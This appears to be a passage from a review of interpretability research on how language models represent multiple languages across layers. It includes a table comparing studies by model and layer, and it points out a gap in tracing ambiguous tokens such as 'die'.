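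Claude 3.5 Haiku shows all three stages in the antonym prompts. It has quotation-mark features for particular languages in early layers, shared features for smallness and opposites in the middle, and "say X in language Y" features near the end. The German neuron in Pythia 70M also fits this account, since it feeds into features for particular German sequences in later layers. Andrylie and colleagues found few language-specific latents in early layers, but their search excluded latents for single tokens, so this finding is not evidence against the account.

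Dividing the layers cleanly by depth would still be too simple. Punglia and colleagues found that even in the middle layers, a common shift explains less than half of the difference between translations. Some language-specific detail could remain there alongside the shared features.

The studies also cover different models and layers:

| Study | Models | Where the researchers looked |
|---|---|---|
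| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku; a smaller model for the overlap measure | Early to late layers |
| Dumas and colleagues | Llama 2 7B in detail; several others up to 70B | All layers |
| Brinkmann and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, Aya 23 8B | Middle layer only |
| Andrylie and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B; some tests on Gemma 2 | Outputs of all MLP layers |
| Bogdanov and Huang | Five models, 1.7B to 4B | Mostly middle and late layers; earlier ones in Phi-3 |
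| Ahmad and colleagues | Eight models, 3B to 70B | Up to three layers for each language, mostly in the upper middle |
| Lasnier and colleagues | Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama models up to 27B | Attention heads in all layers |

Single features have been studied least in the early layers, where the "die" neurons are. The evidence for those neurons comes from SoLU models rather than the ordinary models that supplied the evidence for shared meanings. Nobody appears to have followed an ambiguous token such as "die" through every layer of one ordinary model, in several languages, to see where its language-specific features appear and where shared ones take over.
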